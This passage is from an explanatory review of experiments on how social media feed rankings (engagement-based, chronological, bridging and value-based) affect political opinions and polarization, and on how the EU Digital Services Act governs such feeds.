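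The two groups also differed before the experiment. Users had to choose the newest-first feed, and those who did were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control, which might lead people both to avoid the ranked feed and to react more strongly to it.

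Still, the table is consistent with the idea that a ranked feed changes opinions soon after people start using it. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held much the same opinions as those who had used it all along. Many of those who switched had probably used a ranked feed before, because Twitter introduced one in 2016. If so, either the earlier feed's effect had worn off or the 2023 feed shifted opinions in a different direction.

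### Engagement-based ranking or X itself

The experiment compared two feeds that differed in more than how they ordered posts. The ranked feed added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. It had a smaller share of posts by news organizations than the other feed (11.3% versus 26.7%) and a larger share by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%). The share of conservative posts was also higher in the ranked feed (17.1% versus 14.6%), while the share of liberal posts was only slightly higher (33.0% versus 32.0%). Any of these differences might have influenced opinions.

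Engagement-based ranking could have produced this mixture without anyone at X intending it. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the newest-first feed. If conservative activists get more reactions than news organizations do, a formula that rewards reactions will favour them. Two other findings fit this explanation. Huszár and colleagues found that before Elon Musk bought Twitter, its ranking favoured the mainstream right. Epstein and colleagues found, in data from 2024, that engagement across X matched Republicans' values more closely.

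Musk's ownership of the platform may also have influenced the results. The experiment began more than six months after he took over and ended about ten months before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like the ones they found depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. They couldn't determine how much of the conservative tilt came from users' reactions, changes in who was posting, or decisions by staff.

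The Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election offers a partial comparison, because the researchers wrote the engagement-based ranking themselves and no owner could interfere. They asked participants about six issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy, and about how distant, hostile and morally superior they felt towards the other party. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* found that eight weeks with the engagement-based feed produced no detectable change in how extreme people's positions were, and only a small, non-significant rise in hostility. People did come to think their network disliked the other party more, by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale after the election.

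This suggests that engagement-based ranking doesn't quickly make people more extreme wherever it operates. That doesn't contradict the result on X, because a person can become more conservative without becoming more extreme, as when a moderate liberal moves towards the centre. Northwestern University notes that Bluesky's users lean left, so the most engaging political posts there would probably push people in a different direction from those on X.

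The most plausible reading is that a ranked feed moves opinions towards whatever it promotes, which depends on the platform's users as well as its formula. On X in 2023, the feed promoted conservative activism. Nobody has tested whether the same kind of ranking would move people to the left on a platform with mainly left-wing activists.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that directly changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds, which neither the Facebook studies nor the X study did. The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, ran on X in July and August 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed and rearranged it within about three seconds.

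The extension sent the posts to a language model, which first picked out the political ones. It then checked each of these for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side
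- a biased view of politically disputed facts

In the study, a post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these. About a third of the political posts met this definition, which was roughly one in ten of all the posts people saw.

The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which reduced their exposure to such posts by 91%, and added hostile posts for another, which increased exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group. The researchers could not access all of X's posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

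The day after the experiment, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth towards the other party | Range the true effect probably lies in |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both ranges come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. They are more convincing together because the two changes moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. In those surveys, people also felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. The effect on anger was no longer detectable by the end of the study.

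People who guess the purpose of an experiment may give the answers they think the researchers want. That is unlikely to explain much of the results here, since 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X and most of the rest guessed wrong about what had changed.

Before the change, participants saw on average about 17 hostile posts a day. Removing 91% of them takes away about 15, while increasing them by 23% adds only about 4, yet the two changes moved feelings by a similar amount. Perhaps adding a hostile post affects feelings more than removing one. Nyhan and colleagues raised the same possibility about like-minded posts, but had chosen for ethical reasons not to test an increase. The similarity could also be chance, because the estimates have such wide ranges.

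Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. This is a fair guide to the size of the effects, but not to how long they last. National hostility has built up over decades, whereas the researchers measured a shift one day after a week of changed feeds and don't know whether it lasted. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on duration. It tested five alternative rankings over six months and also found a small fall in affective polarization.

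### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts can affect feelings towards the other party, but not that X's own ranking affects them as much. Their control and treated groups all started from X's ranked feed. Estimating the effect of the ranking itself requires knowing how much hostility it adds. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, 46% of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% in the newest-first feed, so replacing the ranked feed would have cut such tweets by about 17%. If a 91% cut warms feelings by 2.1 degrees and the effect is proportional, a 17% cut would warm them by about 0.4 degrees.

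Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, so their finding that affective polarization didn't change is compatible with Piccardi and colleagues' result. Because the calculation uses different definitions of hostility and tweets from different years, it shows only that the two studies needn't conflict.

The same reasoning applies to Facebook. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources, people saw about one fewer uncivil post a day, whereas the extension on X removed about 15 hostile ones. About half the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' X sample were also political, compared with 6.9% for the median Facebook user in 2020, so the same proportional change affects far more political posts on X.

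The studies also measured different outcomes. Nyhan and colleagues mostly measured whether people's views moved closer to those of their own party or ideology. If everyone had moved slightly to the right, conservatives would have scored higher and liberals lower, and the average might not have changed. Their separate tests for liberals and conservatives should have detected a large shift of this kind but could have missed a small one. Gauthier and colleagues measured the direction of opinions about current events, which people may hold less firmly than their feelings about the parties.

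Earlier exposure probably explains part of the difference between the Facebook experiments and the effect of switching X's ranking on, because nearly all the Facebook participants had used a ranked feed for years. But attitudes can still change after long exposure. Most people in Piccardi and colleagues' study had presumably used X's ranked feed for a long time too, and their feelings changed within a week. A newest-first feed still shows posts from the angry accounts a user follows, whereas the extension in that study moved hostile posts lower in the feed even when they came from those accounts.

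Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation. Leaving removes followed accounts along with the ranking, and some of these experiments have found political effects. Leaving Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections reduced polarization. Leaving it before the 2020 election seemed to make people slightly less likely to vote for Trump, although that result did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance. People who leave also lose news, friends and everything else on Facebook, so these experiments can't show that ranking caused the change.

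Budak and colleagues call it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarization, and none of these results contradicts them. The largest shift in feelings, which Piccardi and colleagues measured with surveys inside the feed, was about 3 degrees on a 100-degree scale. A small effect on opinions could still matter in a close election, but none of the experiments found clear evidence that ranking changed how people voted.

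### Effects outside the experiments' reach

In all of these studies, researchers changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds and passed on posts that ranking had shown them. Guess and colleagues give this as one possible reason for their null result. The studies also do not capture any effect of ranking on what people post, a limitation they share with other experiments on readers. For both reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did.

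Nyhan and colleagues say that their design also can't capture the effects of earlier use or effects that build up over years, and they recommend longer experiments and studies of new users. They found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago. This is weak evidence against a slow build-up, because the recent users may have already had ranked feeds on other apps.

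New users would be best to study, because a researcher could give some of them a ranked feed and others a newest-first feed from their first day, then track both groups for years. Each group would choose which accounts to follow while using its assigned feed. Only a platform could easily run such a study. Platforms rarely cooperate with outside experiments, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Browser extensions let researchers work without permission, but Piccardi and colleagues' extension worked only on desktop computers, and many people use social media mostly on their phones.

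All of these experiments took place in the United States, which has two dominant parties and was already deeply divided. Political loyalties may be easier to change in a country with many parties or a newer democracy. The experiments covered Facebook, Instagram, X and Bluesky but not TikTok, where people mostly watch recommended videos from strangers. If ranking changes opinions mainly by introducing people to new accounts, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, its effect could be larger on TikTok.

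## Other ways of ranking and what they cost

If ranking by engagement causes these harms, feeds ranked by a different goal should cause fewer of them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues tested this idea by moving hostile posts on X. They reasoned that a feed that promotes genuine political dialogue is less likely to polarize people than one that promotes demagoguery. Other researchers have since tried several replacements for engagement, each with drawbacks.

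The simplest replacement is a chronological feed, which removes the platform's predictions of quality as well as engagement. In Meta's 2020 experiment, people with newest-first feeds saw fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and they spent less time on the apps. The other methods still rank posts, but by different criteria.

### Asking people what they think of a post

A platform can add predicted survey answers to a post's score, as YouTube does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did so. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

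Surveys produce few answers, so companies also use clicks on the small X that hides a post, which are easier to collect. In 2022 Facebook used these clicks in a model that predicted which posts a user would dislike. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%. These internal results are good evidence that the choice of goal matters, because Facebook changed one part of the ranking and left the rest alone. They provide little evidence about whether anyone's attitudes changed.

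The results also depend on what people are asked. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. A company can try questions until one gives the ranking it already wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

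Ranking by what users say they want can have drawbacks even when they answer honestly. When Milli and colleagues built Twitter feeds this way, the feeds mostly lost attacks on the user's own side and kept attacks on the other side.

### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking is meant to avoid favoring posts that only one side likes. Suppose Democrats and Republicans rate posts from 1 to 5. An attack on a Republican senator gets 5 from Democrats and 1 from Republicans, while a report on rural hospitals gets 3 from each. Both posts total 6 points, so a ranking by total approval places them equally. A simple bridging formula uses only the lower of the two ratings, so the hospital report scores 3 and ranks above the attack, which scores 1.

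X uses a similar principle to decide which user-written corrections, called Community Notes, appear under posts. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. But that is a correlation, and good comments may not make readers less divided.

A laboratory experiment tested bridging on readers' beliefs. Its lead author was Jason Burton, who had earlier questioned the evidence for moral contagion. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short arguments on six topics. Another 1,000 people gave their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts each and gave their beliefs again. The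 researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

- at random
- by total engagement of any kind
- by approval from the reader's own political side, which they called personalized engagement-based ranking
- by approval from both liberals and conservatives
- by how much the posts were likely to improve the group's accuracy, which they called intelligence-based ranking

The personalized feed left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any of the other feeds, although they rated its posts favourably. However, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen's *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026) reports only "partial support" for the hypotheses that bridging increases agreement and that intelligence-based ranking increases accuracy. Effects varied widely by topic, and neither method was best in every case, according to the Max Planck Institute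 for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026).

The University of Copenhagen describes the experiment's personalized feed as similar to those of Facebook and X, but it resembles them only loosely. The experimental feed showed people only what their own side liked. X predicts each user's reactions, including replies to opponents, and the Twitter audit found that ranking showed users more tweets from the other side. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided feeds than about engagement-based ranking in general. Accuracy-based ranking would be difficult to use outside a laboratory, because a platform would need to judge which posts bring people closer to the truth on subjects where the truth is still disputed.

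Participants could not close the app. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of the researchers, told the Max Planck Institute that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform".

### Five rankings on three platforms

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested many things, including whether users would leave. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two simpler methods. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the methods to Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension sent roughly the first 50 posts on a page to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them.

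The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American users to a control group, which kept each platform's own ranking, or to one of five alternatives:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same ratings but subtracted points for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar features.
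- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict expectations about the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news organizations of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

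Only Diverse Approval used bridging in the sense of approval from both sides, and even it relied on a model's estimate of that approval. The first two methods were based on how people wrote.

The table shows how each group changed compared with the control group. Negative numbers mean less affective polarization in the first column and worse reported experiences in the second. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than one time in twenty if the ranking had no effect.

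| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
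| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The polarization measure combined warmth towards each party with how comfortable people were having friends from it. On the 100-degree warmth scale, people rated their own party an average of about 40 degrees above the other, and the alternative rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. On its own, the 1.5-degree change falls just short of statistical significance. The gap also seems to have narrowed partly because people felt slightly cooler towards their own party, not only because they felt slightly warmer towards the other.

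Reported experiences got slightly worse overall. The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and both probably showed people news they found unpleasant.

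The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even for people who got Add News, which the researchers had designed for that purpose. Trust in other people rose slightly.

### How far to trust the result

An effect of 0.027 SD is tiny, and with about ten outcomes to test, one could look real by luck. If the rankings did nothing, the published estimate and its margin of error imply about a 2.4% chance of a polarization result at least this strong, and about a 22% chance of at least one such result across ten independent tests. Luck is less likely here because the researchers had named polarization in advance as a main outcome and all five rankings moved it in the same direction. But all five were compared with the same control group,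 so an unusual control group could have made them all appear to have the same effect.

Pooling the five groups, which was also planned, gave the study enough people to detect a small average effect, but nobody would use the average of five rankings. The pooled result shows that researchers can design feeds that reduce polarization slightly, but the study was too small to establish which design works best. For example, adding penalties for toxicity seemed to improve Uprank Bridging, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

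X users appear to have been important to the result. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, polarization fell by 0.015 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. The true effect in this smaller group could still be the same as in everyone else, but the study doesn't clearly show that the method works on Facebook and Reddit alone.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, a little over half kept it for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People left at about the same rate in every group, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between them. But those who stayed may be unusually patient, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

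The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. Over half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total, so the altered feeds may have made up less than a tenth of what these people saw. Three of the rankings also ran for less than the full six months. They started in October, and on Facebook only on 21 October, about three months before the last survey. If the effect grows with exposure, changing the phone apps as well would increase it.

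The figures for time spent need more caution. The paper reports almost identical results for all five rankings and for the two Uprank Bridging versions alone. The two calculations should cover different people, and the paper doesn't explain why the results are so close. A simple average of the five rankings gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X. These changes are in the same direction as the reported ones, but the rise on X is less than half the headline figure.

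The paper's title describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is roughly fair for the three sites together, where people spent about 2% less time. But time on Facebook fell by about 7%, enough to matter to its owner. There is no agreed explanation for the rise in time on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, suggests that X had shown its users so many infuriating posts that the alternatives were a relief. That doesn't explain why Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with more agreeable ones, cut time on X by half a minute.

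The experiment can't show that the platforms' own algorithms polarize people by default, because it had no chronological group. Stafford also takes the agreement between the five rankings as a sign that they do, but Add News reduced polarization without removing any posts, and it might have done the same in a chronological feed.

### Limiting the loudest accounts

The Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election included a chronological group. Its redesigned feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", ranked posts from very frequent posters lower. Suppose a network has 10 accounts that post 50 times a day and 990 that post once. The 10 accounts write about a third of all posts. Limiting each account to five posts a day in the feed would cut their share to about 5%, whatever they wrote about. On real networks, the busiest accounts also tend to be more extreme, so such a limit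 would reduce hostility as well as repetition.

According to Northwestern University, the feed that William Brady's team tested also lowered posts likely to be toxic and raised constructive ones. Those are decisions about content, although Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no "top-down decision about content itself". The experiment can't separate the effect of these changes from that of limiting frequent posters.

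People with the redesigned feed saw less toxic and outraged content than those with the engagement-based feed. They also judged more accurately how acceptable others in their network found toxic posts. After the election, they said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. People with a chronological feed also had a positive experience and saw less contentious content, which suggests that ranking by engagement caused much of the trouble and that avoiding it didn't require a sophisticated alternative.

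This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a commercial platform would keep its users. The researchers' simple engagement-based feed may have been easier to beat than X's. Because participants had to log in twice a day, the experiment also could not show whether people would open the app less, which is the most important potential drawback. Its clearest results concern what people saw and what they believed about others. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, similarly concludes that redesigns change what people are shown more clearly than they reduce polarization.

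### Letting users choose their values

Researchers needn't choose one goal for everyone. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rank their own X feeds by the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues had used to study the platform. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the post's score is

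score = Σ (user's weight for a value × post's rating for that value)

Suppose a user sets tradition to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to zero. A post about a village festival, rated 5 for tradition, scores 5. A post boasting about a promotion, rated 6 for achievement, scores −3. A post about a daughter who took over the family farm and won a prize, rated 4 for tradition and 6 for achievement, scores 4 − 3 = 1 and ranks between the other two.

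In the first experiment, 141 participants looked at pairs of unlabelled feeds, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X, and tried to pick the one that reflected the value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did well when the value was caring (89.7%), but no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting other people (47.1%).

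In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. Finer control may therefore make it harder for users to tell whether the controls are working. Some people given all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, while others resented being limited to a few.

The order of posts in these feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order (a correlation of 0.06). In X's feeds, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values. When 47 people could adjust every slider, they boosted values such as caring and equality the most. This fits the idea that engagement is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. But participants only had to recognize their feeds, and nobody measured whether they would keep using them for a month. X's engagement-based system had also already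 chosen the roughly 200 posts available for each comparison, so the sliders could only reorder those posts.

### The judgements inside the software

Every method except a chronological feed relies on software, people or both to judge posts, and those judgements can be wrong. The language model that rated values differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on the seven-step scale. A single human rater differed from the others by 1.07 points, so the model was about as reliable as a person. An error of one point can still move a post far up or down the feed.

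Other tools were tested less. Stray and colleagues removed a rating for "nuance" from Uprank Bridging because it mostly measured comment length. They never systematically checked the language model used to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. For Challenging Stereotypes, the designers began with lists of sources from ChatGPT and Claude, then set limits on partisan, pessimistic and conspiratorial content by judging which examples were suitable.

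Reasonable people would set those limits differently. A ranking that penalizes moral outrage also penalizes someone who is rightly angry about police abuse. Bridging has a similar problem, because a demand for civil rights that one side strongly opposes gets a low score however just it is. A platform that used it for everything could favour agreeable politics and make it harder for unpopular causes to win people over. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive rather than eliminate it, and they measured hostility between the parties instead of agreement on policy. Their aim is sensible, but a company could use their methods for a different one.

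Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta, responded to a similar worry about social engineering in his interview with Hendrix. "Not making a choice is still a choice," he said, adding that it isn't natural for political posts to compete for engagement. He is right that engagement is no more neutral than other goals, but his reply doesn't address who should choose the goal or how users would find out when it changes.

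### What European law requires

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The Act does not specify what companies must rank by. Article 27(3) requires the choice between versions to be directly and easily accessible, and Article 25 forbids manipulative design. The separate duties to assess and reduce risks, in Articles 34 and 35, apply to the ranking that most people use.

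A feed without profiling can still reward engagement, for example by showing everyone the most popular videos in their country. Toxic political posts might do well in such a feed, since the Bluesky researchers mainly blamed platform-wide popularity for amplifying them.

Campaigners have driven much of the enforcement of the right to choose. In April 2025 four organizations complained about Facebook and Instagram, which had chronological feeds but didn't let users make them the default. The complaint, published by the German civil rights group GFF (2025), argued that this breached all three articles. Bits of Freedom's *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025) explains that the design made it harder to keep a feed without profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch group, then sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands keep such a feed as their default.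 In March 2026 EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar complaint about YouTube, calling its option for a feed without profiling counter-intuitive and difficult to reach. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* also reported limited access to such feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat.

The European Commission has concentrated on risk. Its findings on addictive design and rabbit holes were still preliminary in early November 2026. In 2026 it also preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off its services, according to ÖIAT's *Private by Default, Protected by Design?* (2026).

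Companies write their own risk assessments, which makes the duty hard to enforce without inside information. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal data that came out in American lawsuits. The companies had presented screen-time tools, reminders to take a break and parental controls as protections for minors, but often fewer than 2% of minors used them.

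Few people choose a different feed. In 2022, researchers working with Twitter estimated that between 1 and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. Comparable public figures for the feeds that Article 38 requires are hard to find. People who dislike profiling may still keep the default because they don't know about the option, dislike the chronological feed more, or don't care enough to look through the settings. In a 2024 poll commissioned by campaigners and reported in The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*, 55% of EU residents said they were uncomfortable with profiling.

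Meta's own data suggest that default settings strongly affect what people use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 internal document on hidden like counts, the feature from Project Daisy. When users had to switch it on themselves, 0.72% did, compared with 35% who left it on when Meta made it the default. If feeds without profiling followed the same pattern, making them the default would increase their use about fiftyfold, though most people would still switch back.
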